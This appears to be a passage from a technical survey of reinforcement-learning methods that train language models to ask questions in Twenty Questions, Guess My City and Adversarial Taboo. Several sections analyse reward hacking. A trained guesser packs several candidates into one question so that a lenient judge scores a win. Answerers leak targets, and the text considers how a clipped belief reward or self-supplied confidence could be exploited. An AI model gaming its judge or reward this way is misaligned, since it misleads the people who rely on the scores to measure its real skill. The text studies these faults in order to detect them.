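where the sum runs over the guesser's turns, π is the guesser in training and π_ref is the reference model. D is positive if training has made the guesser's side of the dialogue more likely. The preference step raises

log σ( β · [ D(better) − D(worse) ] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. Only the difference matters here, so this step can make both dialogues less likely as long as the worse one falls further. Tajwar and colleagues therefore kept the imitation of the better dialogue as a second term.

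The untrained guesser played 20 games on each target. It won at least once on 84.0 percent of the Twenty Questions targets and 95.8 percent of the cities, which produced 1,259 and 479 pairs respectively. Targets it never found produced no pairs, just as a group of games that were all lost produces zero advantage in GRPO with a win-only reward.

After training, the success rate rose on all ten kinds of task, by an average of 47 percent of its original value. The guesser also needed fewer turns, and most of the improvement in the two guessing games carried over to LMRL Gym's targets, which were not in the training data. On Twenty Questions, Tajwar and colleagues also tried concentrating on groups of targets where game length varied most relative to its average. After three rounds, this beat random selection by 1.4 percentage points.

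### The city that the answerer gave away

GPT-4o-mini, the answerer in Guess My City, is instructed not to reveal the city's name under any circumstances. At every turn, GPT-4o-mini also acts as a judge in a separate conversation, to catch games that the answerer wrongly counts as won. Tajwar and colleagues print part of a game in which the city was Camagüey, Cuba, and both safeguards failed.

1. The guesser names Santiago de Cuba and adds that this is its twelfth and final question, although the rules allow twenty.
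2. The answerer replies that the guess is wrong, thanks the guesser for playing and says that the city was Camagüey.
3. The guesser writes that it was close, and names Camagüey several times while going over the clues.
4. The judge does not object.

The last step follows from the judge's instructions, which are to check whether the guesser has asked directly for the name and whether it has named the right city. The sample prompt for this game shows the judge only the guesser's latest message. In step 3 the guesser names the right city without asking for anything, so the judge applied its rules correctly. The leak was in the answerer's message, so a stronger judge with the same prompt would probably have made the same decision, but one that saw the whole dialogue could have caught the leak.

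The answerer revealed the answer once the guesser had announced its last question, as people often do when a game is over. The guesser may not have been trying to trick the answerer, but if this game were the preferred one in a training pair, the guesser would still learn to announce the end of the game early.

Tajwar and colleagues read 200 successful games from the four kinds of task in which a language model gives the answers, and found this kind of leak in three, or 1.5 percent. The share among the preferred dialogues could be higher, because a leak can shorten a game and the method selects the shortest win. Suppose that ten of the 20 games on each target succeed, that 1.5 percent of successes contain a leak, and that a game with a leak is always the shortest. Then 14 percent of the preferred dialogues would contain a leak (1 − 0.985¹⁰). The real share is probably lower, since a leak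 as late as the one in the Camagüey game saves few turns.

The larger GPT-4o leaked much less, and Tajwar and colleagues never saw it give away a city. They used GPT-4o-mini because of the cost.

### Why fixed replies work in only one of the games

In Twenty Questions, a program accepts only "yes", "no" and "Goal reached" from the answerer, so the answerer cannot print the target's name. If five attempts produce none of these replies, the program discards the game. The answerer can still give a false yes or no. GPT-4o-mini sometimes announced "Goal reached" when the guesser had not named the target, so this game also has a judge.

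Guess My City cannot use such a list, because a question about the city's food or landmarks has no fixed set of answers. Allowing only yes and no would turn it into Twenty Questions about cities. A program can search replies for the city's name, as in ArCHer, but a reply can identify a city without naming it. In a game that Auzina and colleagues print, the target is the Indian city of Ujjain, and the guesser asks whether the city is in the state of Karnataka. The answerer says no and adds that the city has links to the Kumbh Mela festival and the Mahakaleshwar temple. The temple is in Ujjain, and the guesser names the city on its next turn. This reply is hard to call a fault, because PAPRIKA instructs the answerer to be as informative as the rules allow.

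Free-form replies also have an advantage, because extra detail can expose a false answer. In another game about Ujjain, the answerer denied that the city was in India, then placed it in central India in its next reply. The guesser recovered and won, but a simple "no" could have sent it searching through other countries. If 5 percent of yes-or-no answers are false, independently of one another, the chance that ten in a row are true is about 60 percent.

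### How to find each fault

False answers usually make the guesser lose, so the proxy reward understates its skill. But if the guesser adapts to the false answers, it can earn a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Suppose an answerer always denies that a tomato is a fruit. A guesser trained with it can learn to guess "tomato" when told that a red, juicy food is not a fruit. It will win those games but lose when the answerer is a person who calls a tomato a fruit. An experimenter can find such errors by giving the recorded questions to a more accurate answerer or by rewording each question and asking it again. Some errors are obvious from the transcript. In one of Auzina and colleagues' customer-service dialogues, a simulated customer keeps switching between calling the same car a Honda and a Toyota.

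Changing the answerer at test time shows how much the guesser's performance depends on the answerer it trained with. Auzina and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter guesser, and the table gives its success rates in Twenty Questions.

| Answerer at test time | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, used in training | 13.3% | 35.7% | 22.3 |
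| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 31.2% | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 37.6% | 21.2 |

The paper concludes that the guesser did not rely on quirks of Qwen3-14B, the answerer it was trained with. When DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the answers instead, almost the whole gain remains, so most of the improvement looks real. With Qwen3-235B, the gain shrinks by more than a third. Part of the gain may have depended on Qwen3-14B, or Qwen3-235B may be stricter about what counts as a correct guess.

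Programs can give false answers too, but these are easier to find because a program makes the same mistake every time, so one example is enough. Tajwar and colleagues used a program for Wordle because GPT-4o-mini could not produce accurate feedback. In their printed example, the guess is BOOST and the target is TOAST. The program reports that the third letter, O, is elsewhere in the word, when it should be grey. In a sample game, the trained guesser gets this feedback and tries to work out where the second O belongs.

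A leak raises the proxy because it lets the guesser win without narrowing down the possibilities itself. An experimenter can find the most obvious leaks by searching the answerer's replies for the target, including its other names and spellings. To detect hints such as the temple in Ujjain, the experimenter could show a single reply to a fresh model and ask it to name the city. If the model often succeeds, the win rate is a poor measure of the quality of the guesser's questions.

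The judge's mistakes change the score directly. If it accepts wrong guesses, the guesser can learn to produce whatever the judge accepts. In Auzina and colleagues' setup, for example, a question that listed three kinds of apple counted as a win. If the judge rejects correct guesses, a good dialogue can be labelled the worse one in a preference pair. GPT-4o-mini often treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities. Exact string matching would make that mistake every time, and would also reject "a glove" when the target is "Gloves".

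A program with a list of alternative names can check the judge's decisions, and a person can read the games where the two disagree. The check has to include games the judge rejected. Tajwar and colleagues' sample of 200 contained only successes, so it could not show how often the judge had counted a correct guess as a failure.

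## Rewarding questions for the information they bring

A reward given only for winning gives no credit to good questions in a game the guesser loses. ArCHer addresses this by training a critic to estimate what each question is worth. Other researchers calculate a question's worth directly, either from how evenly it divides the remaining possibilities or from how far the reply moves the guesser's own estimate towards the hidden target. Both measures are proxies for finding the target, which is what the experimenter wants the guesser to do.

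### Expected information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. When n objects are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, so eight objects give 3 bits. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a question q is the entropy before the reply minus the average entropy after it:

EIG(q) = H(before) − Σ_f P(f) · H(after reply f)

Suppose the target is equally likely to be an elk, fox, hamster, buffalo, chicken, robin, starling or partridge, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. "Is it a bird?" splits the list 4–4. Either reply leaves four animals, or 2 bits, so the expected information gain (EIG) is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. "Is it a fox?" splits the list 1–7. A yes, with probability 1/8, leaves no uncertainty, and a no leaves log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.46 bits, so the EIG is 0.54 bits.

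*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) shows that when all possibilities are equally likely and the number of possible replies is fixed, a question has the highest expected information gain (EIG) if its replies divide the possibilities into equal groups. The best yes-or-no question therefore splits them in half.

EIG measures only the information expected from the next reply, not the chance of winning. With four equally likely animals left and one question to go, a guesser that maximises EIG would ask a question that splits them evenly, which gains 1 bit but cannot win. Naming one of the animals gains an average of only 0.81 bits but wins a quarter of the time.

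### Pairs of good and bad questions

*Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) used expected information gain (EIG) to build preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each pair compares two questions asked at the same point in a game, whereas PAPRIKA's pairs compare whole games. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat produced all the data.

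1. The model sees eight candidates, four from each of two categories, and asks a question.
2. In a separate role, it answers that question for every candidate, which shows how the question splits the list.
3. It keeps proposing questions until one splits the remaining candidates evenly. That question is then paired with each rejected question whose EIG was below 0.8 bits.
4. The reply to the good question joins the dialogue, and the process repeats.

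In this way, 10,000 games yielded 55,000 pairs. With eight candidates, a 2–6 split has an EIG of 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, so only 1–7 splits and questions that reveal nothing count as bad. Once four candidates remain, naming one of them also has an EIG of 0.81, so from then on the pairs discourage only questions that reveal nothing.

The untrained model often asked useless questions. After learning that the target was not a bird, it would ask whether the target was a mammal, although only mammals were left. In the test games closest to the training data, 74 percent of the untrained model's questions after a "no" had an EIG of zero. DPO reduced this to 62 percent.

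Mazzaccara and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on games that contained only even splits. The table gives each version's solve rate, then its average EIG in the games it won. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and each row covers 90 games.

| Candidates | Untrained | Fine-tuned on even splits | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, familiar categories | 56.7%, 0.34 bits | 46.6%, 0.41 bits | 68.9%, 0.45 bits |
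| Everyday things | 51.1%, 0.29 bits | 42.2%, 0.31 bits | 61.1%, 0.40 bits |
| Celebrities | 71.1%, 0.35 bits | 46.7%, 0.39 bits | 72.2%, 0.47 bits |

DPO raised both the EIG and the solve rate in every row, and shortened won games by about two questions. Fine-tuning raised the EIG but lowered the solve rate every time. This may mean that EIG stopped tracking success at the game, or it may be an effect of averaging EIG over won games only. A guesser that lost more of the difficult games could have a higher average without asking better questions.

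In a harder test with 29 candidates, the model solved 9 of 29 games after DPO training, compared with 5 before, while its average EIG fell from 0.31 to 0.28 bits. With so few games, neither change is strong evidence of a real effect.

### Scoring questions against a fixed list

Mazzaccara and colleagues include the candidates in the guesser's prompt. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, use a list of candidates only to calculate the reward. Their guesser, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, is given the category and the dialogue so far, writes out its reasoning and asks a question. GPT-5 then estimates the probability of a yes, no or maybe reply for each of 200 animals. The training code calculates the question's expected information gain (EIG) from these estimates and the earlier replies. GRPO compares eight attempts at the next question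 in the same dialogue.

Using answer probabilities lets the reward account for vague questions. If the answer to "Is it cute?" would be yes half the time for every animal, it provides no information about the target, and the expected information gain (EIG) is zero.

The researchers compared this reward with the information that the reply actually brought in each game. In the eight-animal example, "Is it a fox?" brings 3 bits if the target is the fox and only 0.19 bits otherwise. The average is still 0.54 bits, but when the target is the fox, this lucky guess earns three times as much as "Is it a bird?" Rewarding the expected gain removes this luck because the expected gain doesn't depend on which animal is the target.

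The guesser trained on expected gain solved 43.3 percent of games with animals that had not been training targets, compared with 34.0 percent for the guesser trained on actual gain. It also gained more information per question, 0.48 bits against 0.42 (0.330 and 0.290 in the paper's units, nats). It did better on plants and countries too, but worse on celebrities, where it solved 17.3 percent of games against 23.3 percent.

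Each figure comes from 150 games and a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The design of the actual-gain reward may also contribute. Kriz and colleagues show that, because only 100 of the 200 animals were training targets, this reward includes an unintended bonus for questions whose replies differ between those 100 and the full list.

The choice of list had a larger effect. One guesser trained with a list of 100 mammals, although its prompt still said the category was animals. The reward measured information correctly for that list, but the test games also included other animals. "Is it a mammal?" has an EIG of about zero when every target is a mammal, so training did not reward asking it. This guesser solved 16.7 percent of animal games, compared with 41.3 percent for a guesser trained with 100 mixed animals. On targets that were not mammals, it did worse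 than the model had before training.

Kriz and colleagues also tried rewarding the information gained over several questions. They built a simulated diagnosis task in which one test gives no information about the disease but reveals which other tests will be useful. A policy rewarded for the information gained over two tests learned to take that test first. After five tests, its results identified the disease 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 percent for a policy rewarded only for the information from the next test. In Twenty Questions, looking further ahead made little difference, with average gains of at most 0.02 bits per question.

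Training this way also saves time during play. The trained guesser took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM, a method in which the model proposes candidates and estimates EIG before each question.

A separate guesser, trained on Twenty Questions about diseases, then questioned simulated patients in MediQ, a medical benchmark, while GPT-5 made the diagnoses. After five questions, accuracy on 95 skin cases was 94.7 percent, up from 90.5 percent with the untrained questioner. On 92 cases from other specialties, it was 90.2 percent, up from 84.8 percent. Together, that is nine more correct diagnoses in 187 cases. Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of questioning here, since Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a 30-billion-parameter model answered 60 to 70 percent of MediQ cases correctly without asking anything.

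### The guesser's own belief as a reward

The method of Auzina and colleagues, ΔBelief-RL, needs neither a list of candidates nor a second model to estimate each question's value. Auzina and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It relies on the fact that the experimenter knows the target. After each reply, the training code adds the words "Is the secret" to the dialogue and reads off the probability b_t that the guesser would continue with the target's name. The guesser never sees this check. The reward is based on the change since the previous turn:

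ΔBelief_t = log b_t − log b_{t−1}

If a reply raises the probability from 1 to 8 percent, the change is log 8 = 2.08, using natural logarithms.

For a guesser that reasons perfectly, ΔBelief is the information the reply actually brought. "Is it a bird?" would double the probability of the right animal, a gain of log 2, or 1 bit. ΔBelief therefore rewards lucky guesses, just as the actual-gain reward that did worse in most of Kriz and colleagues' tests does. ΔBelief also depends on how well the guesser's probabilities follow the evidence. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, which tracked the same probabilities in Twenty Questions, reports that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs.

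Auzina and colleagues tested the measure before training on it. They had Qwen3 models read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that the probability of the target rose steadily, and faster in games that DeepSeek won. They also let a guesser draft eight questions at every turn, got replies to all of them and kept the one with the largest ΔBelief. The guesser won more games with this selection, which shows that ΔBelief can identify useful questions, though the method cannot work in real play because it requires knowing the target.

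The full reward for turn t is

r_t = r_eog + λ · max(ΔBelief_t, 0) + r_p

where r_eog is the end-of-game reward, 2 for a win and 0 for a loss, and every turn of the game receives it. The weight λ is 0.1. The last term, r_p, subtracts 0.05 for every turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one.

ΔBelief-RL plays 16 games with the same target and, unlike simple GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each turn:

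A_t^i = (r_t^i − mean of r_t over the group) / std of r_t over the group

In four lost games, the third reply might multiply the target's probability by 10, 2, 1 and 0.5. A reward only for winning would give all four games zero advantage. With the reward for information, if the penalties are equal, the third questions have advantages of 1.65, −0.06, −0.80 and −0.80.

The comparison is rough because the four dialogues have diverged by the third turn. A guesser that has narrowed the target to a few fruits has less probability left to gain than one still asking whether the target is alive. Each question is also judged only on its own reply and the final result, so a question that leads to a better one later gets no belief reward for doing so.

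### What the belief reward achieved

Auzina and colleagues started with the 10,000 most common English nouns. They removed words that a language model considered unsuitable, and words that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to find in 32 games. The guessers were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with their reasoning mode switched off. The researchers first trained each guesser by supervised fine-tuning on successful Gemini games for 341 words, then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 other words. Qwen3-14B was both answerer and judge.

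The table gives success rates on the test words. The outcome-based guesser was trained with ordinary GRPO, using the same rewards and penalties but without the belief term.

| Guesser | Fine-tuned only | Outcome-based | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.97% | 16.54% | 24.80% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.34% | 24.36% | 33.72% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 35.65 percent for the larger ΔBelief-RL guesser, the figure used in the earlier comparison of answerers.) DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, won 14.35 percent of its games. Given eight games per word, the 4-billion-parameter ΔBelief-RL model found 64.0 percent of the words at least once, and the outcome-based model found 59.1 percent. This gap is about half as wide as the gap in their win rates, so much of the benefit comes from winning more reliably on words that the outcome-based model also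 finds sometimes.

The nine-point lead is too large to be noise in the test games, but it cannot all be credited to the belief term, because ΔBelief-RL also assigns advantages turn byturn. The penalty for a repeated question therefore falls on that question, while ordinary GRPO spreads it over the whole game. Training a guesser with turn-level advantages but no belief term would separate the two effects. In tests on the training words, the full reward did best, and of the terms added for stability, the small penalty per turn had the largest effect.

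The weight λ has to be small. Validation results were best at 0.1, and training was also stable at 0.05. It collapsed at 0.5 or more, probably because the belief term could then easily outweigh the result of the game. ΔBelief ranged from about −22 to 24. With λ = 0.1, a single reply needs a ΔBelief of 20 to add as much reward as a win, which means multiplying the target's probability by almost 500 million. With λ = 0.5, a ΔBelief of 4 is enough, which means multiplying the probability by about 55. Auzina and colleagues don't describe how the guessers played after training collapsed, so it is unclear whether the guessers had found a way to raise the belief reward without winning or had stopped working.

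Another concern is that the guesser being trained also supplies the probabilities used to calculate its reward. It could increase its reward by becoming confident too quickly, without asking better questions. Kriz and colleagues keep their list and GPT-5's estimates separate from the guesser so that the standard stays fixed during training.

The published results neither confirm nor rule out this problem. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the target's probability rose faster after ΔBelief-RL training, which could be due to better questions, more confident beliefs or both. In the smaller model, it rose no faster than before training, yet the success rate more than doubled. Comparing each model's beliefs before and after training on the same recorded games would show whether the beliefs had changed.

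A question might also earn reward for its wording alone, because a language model's probability for a word depends partly on which words have already appeared. For example, a question that mentions carrots and potatoes might make "onion" more likely whatever the reply. Comparing b after a yes and after a no to the same question would reveal this.

### A fall followed by a recovery

Suppose the target's probability goes from 1 percent to 8, back to 1, and then to 8 again. The changes in log probability are +2.08, −2.08 and +2.08. Without clipping, they add up to 2.08, the same reward the guesser would get for going directly from 1 to 8 percent. The sum is always log b_T − log b_0, whatever happens in between. Potential-based shaping rewards cancel in the same way, but this reward lacks the final adjustment that the shaping theorem requires.

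The formula, however, replaces the fall with zero. The total is now 4.16, so the detour earns twice as much as the direct route. With λ = 0.1, the extra reward is 0.21, and the two extra turns subtract only 0.10. On these two terms alone, any fall and recovery by a factor of more than about 2.7 increases the net reward.

This follows from the formula, but nobody has reported a guesser that exploited it. Turn-level GRPO also weakens the incentive, because it never adds up the rewards across turns. The question that causes the fall gets no belief reward and no share of the reward for the later recovery. A smaller distortion remains, in that a question that only undoes a misunderstanding gets as much reward as one that makes new progress. Auzina and colleagues' guessers came to ask fewer questions and repeat themselves less than the outcome-based ones, rather than stretching out the game.

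If replies were truthful and the guesser reasoned perfectly, the target's probability could never fall, so clipping would change nothing. But real guessers misread replies. In one printed game, the target is "honeycrisp" and the guesser asks about a red apple, "such as a Granny Smith, Gala, or Red Delicious". The answerer says no, which could easily lead the guesser to consider every kind of apple less likely.

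Auzina and colleagues clipped the reward because this worked better than leaving it unclipped, which could let large negative values swamp the reward for winning and make training unstable. Clipping also did better than squashing the values into a fixed range or measuring beliefs with a slowly updated copy of the model.

### "Such as carrot, onion or potato"

Under the judge's instructions in Twenty Questions, any question that mentions the target wins the game. The trained guesser learned to exploit this by adding examples to its questions. For instance, it asks whether the target is a vegetable such as a carrot, onion or potato. If the target is one of the three, the guesser wins without having to say which.

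Suppose eight objects remain, four vegetables and four fruits. "Is it a vegetable?" has an EIG of 1 bit and cannot win. If the guesser adds three of the vegetables to the question as examples, it wins three times in eight. Otherwise, a plain yes leaves only the fourth vegetable, and a no leaves the four fruits. The EIG rises to 1.41 bits, more than a question with only two possible replies can have, because "finished" is now a third possible reply. A question that named all eight objects would win at once but have an EIG of zero, because the reply would be certain in advance.

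There is a good case for calling this skilful play if the aim is to win under this judge. The guesser's instructions ask for a single yes-or-no question and do not forbid examples. Auzina and colleagues deliberately allowed indirect guesses, and describe the habit as the "optimal policy given the environment". Examples also make a vague category clearer, and a yes that doesn't end the game shows that the target is one of the less obvious members.

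One reason to call it hacking is that the player in the ordinary game has to name the object. A human player who got a yes to "Is it a carrot, an onion or a potato?" would still have to find out which one it was. Some other researchers' rules reflect this. Mazzaccara and colleagues count a question that names several candidates as a win only if it names the target more often than any of the others. LMRL Gym's checker requires the target to be the only noun in the question. But the game in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2023) had the same loophole, since any question containing the exact answer won.

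Auzina and colleagues closed this loophole in Guess My City, where a check rejects guesses that propose several cities at once. They describe such guesses as a way to "artificially increase the success rate". The same objection seems to apply to listing vegetables.

Questions that list possibilities also take more work to answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that the most informative question may be one that lists every possibility and asks which is right, but that such a question is neither natural nor user-friendly. They therefore subtract a penalty for obtaining an answer from a question's expected information gain (EIG). ΔBelief-RL applies the same 0.05 penalty to each turn, whether the question names one object or six.

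Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the guesser's habit of listing candidates is reward hacking only if the change of policy lowers the true reward. The true reward can be taken as the share of games in which the guesser names the target alone rather than in a list. Nobody has reported that figure for Twenty Questions, but training probably raised it. In Guess My City, where lists could not win, the larger ΔBelief-RL guesser still beat the outcome-based one by 12.6 percentage points. It kept the habit even there, opening one game by asking about a major city "like New York, London, or Paris". Most likely, the guesser became better at the game and the lenient judge made the improvement look larger than it was.

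A guesser can win by mentioning the target in passing, but its prompt does not say so. This matters most for the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2. The trained guessers had thousands of games in which to discover the rule and DeepSeek had none, so part of DeepSeek's deficit may come from not knowing it. The comparison with outcome-based training is fairer because both guessers could learn the rule, although one may have used it more.

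The tests with other answerers do not settle the matter, although most of the improvement remained in them. They used different models to apply the rule but, as far as the published instructions show, kept the same rule, so a list containing the target would still have won.

The judge could easily apply a stricter test by answering a list with a plain yes and letting the game continue until the guesser names one object. Huang and colleagues also suggest measuring whether the information gathered is enough to determine the target, whatever answer the model gives. The honeycrisp game would fail on this measure, because the guesser won by asking whether the fruit was a honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple, and it could not have worked out which from the earlier replies.

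## Adversarial Taboo: a hidden word and an opponent

Unlike in the earlier games, the answerer in Adversarial Taboo gains from the guesser's failure. The answerer, called the attacker, knows the hidden word and tries to make the guesser, called the defender, say it without realising. The attacker may not say the word. The defender tries to identify the word first and has one chance to name it.

Suppose the target is "umbrella". The attacker asks how the defender gets ready for bad weather, and the defender mentions a warm coat. The attacker then asks what fills the pavements of London on a wet morning. From here the game can end in three ways:

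- The defender answers "commuters with umbrellas". The attacker wins, because the plural counts.
- The defender announces that it knows the word and names "umbrella". The defender wins.
- The defender answers "puddles" and stays just as vague until the turns run out. The game is a tie.

### Programs against people

Yao, Zhong and colleagues introduced Adversarial Taboo in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019). They point out that in ordinary Taboo, where the players cooperate, a player can get a partner to say "memory" by asking "Long short-term what?" An opponent would recognise the purpose of such a direct question.

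They first wrote strategies by hand for programs that ask and answer questions using Wikipedia, improving the attacker and the defender in turn. The table gives the results for one of the two answering programs they tried.

| Attacker | Defender | Attacker wins | Defender wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the target directly | Answers everything | 99.5% | – | 0.5% |
| Asks about the target directly | Names the word when confident | 39.7% | 59.9% | 0.4% |
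| Asks about related things | Names the word when confident | 70.8% | 26.1% | 3.1% |
| Asks about related things | Also holds back its best answer | 55.7% | 28.5% | 15.8% |

The last defender gives its second-best answer if that answer is relevant enough, and saves the best one for its guess. This strategy made ties five times as common.

A program then attacked native English speakers, using Reddit posts whose original replies had contained the target word. In 50 games where the people did not know they were playing, the program won 60 percent and tied the rest. In another 50 where they knew the rules, it won 46 percent, lost 10 percent and tied 44 percent. The difference of seven wins could easily be chance in samples this small. The same attack had beaten two undefended chatbots less often, in 37 and 29 percent of games, perhaps because people follow a topic more closely. With "bull" as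 the target, the program kept talking about basketball until its opponent mentioned the Bulls.

### One model in both roles

Five years later, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the game for training in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. Their method, SPAG, has one model play both sides. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA-2-7B and to Baichuan-2-13B, from the Chinese company Baichuan.

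1. GPT-4 plays against itself, with one game for each of 30,000 common words.
2. The model learns to imitate the winner's moves in these games, with a KL penalty.
3. The model plays a copy of itself on a list of 50,000 words, with at most five turns per game.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the attacker's moves in games the attacker won, and of the defender's moves in games the defender won. Ordinary instruction-following examples, mixed in, help to preserve the model's other abilities.
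5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat twice more.

The winner gets a reward of +1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a tie. Step 4 uses only the +1 rewards and doesn't penalise losing moves, because negative rewards made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability.

SPAG divides the +1 reward among the winner's moves, with each move receiving 0.8 times as much as the player's next one. Cheng and colleagues intend the shares to add up to 1, though their printed formula gives a somewhat smaller total. With a total of 1, the moves in a three-turn win receive about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. In a one-turn win, a single move receives the whole reward, so the scheme favours short games. It also assumes that later moves matter more, regardless of their content. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) instead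 estimates each move's worth from how often games containing it ended in a win. This method had a higher average win rate than SPAG's across six other games, including Connect Four.

A second shortcut, treating every position as even because the players are copies of each other, is inaccurate. One role can be easier than the other even when the players are equally skilled, and a position is no longer even once the attacker has given a revealing clue. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and subtracted a separate running average of reward for each role. Without this subtraction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning.

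SPAG improved play. On 168 everyday objects, the win rate against GPT-4 rose with every round, and later defenders were harder to beat. The 50,000 training words probably included most of these objects, so the test provides little evidence about play with unfamiliar words.

### What victory stands for

Cheng and colleagues wanted to improve general reasoning rather than skill at Adversarial Taboo, so winning is the proxy reward and reasoning ability outside the game is the true reward. They measured that ability with seven reasoning tests and MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and problem-solving. The table gives the geometric mean of the eight scores.

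| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Instruction examples only, best of three rounds | 50.82 | 53.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction examples | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Proxy and true reward rose together, except that Baichuan-2's MMLU score fell from 59.00 to 57.75. But much of the improvement came before any self-play. The fairest comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows, because in both, the model has already learned from GPT-4's games and then gets further training. Self-play is ahead by 0.49 points on LLaMA-2 and 0.29 on Baichuan-2, and Cheng and colleagues give no margin of error. Three rounds of self-play widen the gap but also involve more training than the single round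 of instruction examples.

Cheng and colleagues also tried cooperative games. After imitation and self-play on Twenty Questions, LLaMA-2 averaged 47.79, below its untrained score. With Guess My City, self-play lowered the average from 49.46 to 48.78. They attribute Adversarial Taboo's advantage to its opponent. That may be right, but the games also differ in other ways. The cooperative dialogues came from LMRL Gym, whose lists of objects and cities are far smaller than Taboo's list of tens of thousands of words. Cheng and colleagues also blame the narrow range of topics for the poor result with Guess My City.

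A better control would use the same self-play games, discounts and instruction examples as SPAG, but pick each game's winner by coin toss and train on that player's moves. Any improvement in the control would come from the extra training, and only SPAG's additional improvement over the control could be due to winning. Adding a cooperative game with the same 50,000 words could isolate the effect of the opponent.

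SPAG has no control of this kind, but *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) applied one to reinforcement learning on logic problems. With the data, model and training budget unchanged, a random reward lowered the average on outside tests by 1.33 points, and a reward for correct formatting alone lowered it by 0.03. The improvement in that experiment therefore depended on rewarding correct answers.

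Work on other games gives the general idea some support. In Liu and colleagues' work, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5, while imitating 25,000 expert games raised it only to 39.7. Playing against random opponents did not help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points from self-play and about half that from imitation. In *Playpen*, imitating dialogue games, including cooperative Taboo, improved play but harmed other skills, whereas GRPO improved play without harming them. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that a model can also win through rules of thumb, such as "King beats Queen", that are useless outside the game.

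### Anticipating an opponent that learns

PPO improves a player as if its opponent will stay the same. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FoPO, which adds a correction for the opponent's learning.

Let O¹(θ₁, θ₂) be the first player's objective when the players have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and O² the second player's. FoPO supposes that the opponent will take a training step Δ = η∇₂O², where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η sets how much weight foresight gets. The first player's objective after that step is approximately

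O¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δ) ≈ O¹(θ₁, θ₂) + Δ · ∇₂O¹

Improving this adds a term to the first player's usual update:

η (∇₂O¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂O²

The first factor measures how much a change in the opponent matters to the first player, and the second measures how the first player's behaviour changes what the opponent learns. A trick question that the defender would learn to spot after one loss is therefore worth less than one that would keep working. The second derivative is slow to compute, so FoPO approximates it with products of first derivatives. Even so, FoPO still takes 3 to 3.5 times as long as PPO. The foresight in the formula concerns the opponent's next training update, not its next sentence.

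Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 32,000 Taboo dialogues, 23,000 from SPAG's GPT-4 games and 9,000 from new games by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 9,000 target words, using the same payoffs as SPAG. When the trained models played each other, those trained with FoPO won more often than those trained with PPO, GRPO or ArCHer, and a version of FoPO built on GRPO did best.

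The outside test used seven tasks from γ-Bench, a set of game-theory problems that includes an auction and the division of a sum of money. These tasks cover a narrower range than general reasoning and are more similar to the training game.

| Training on Taboo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 56.7 | 59.9 |
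| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then ArCHer | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then FoPO | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then FoPO built on GRPO | 59.2 | 61.5 |

The first row is recalculated from the task scores. The paper prints an average of 51.49 for untrained Qwen, which would mean fine-tuning added 6.5 points, but the seven task scores imply a gain of 0.3. Llama's average did rise with fine-tuning, but unevenly across tasks. Its score on a restaurant dilemma rose from 69.6 to 95.4, while its auction score fell from 28.9 to 18.0.

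Comparing FoPO with PPO is more informative, because both start from the same fine-tuned model and train on the same game with the same reward. FoPO leads by 2.5 points on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen. It is less clear that this lead comes from anticipating an opponent, because FoPO also beat PPO by 2.2 and 2.4 points when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on Twenty Questions and Guess My City, which have no opponent. The extra term may help training in some other way.

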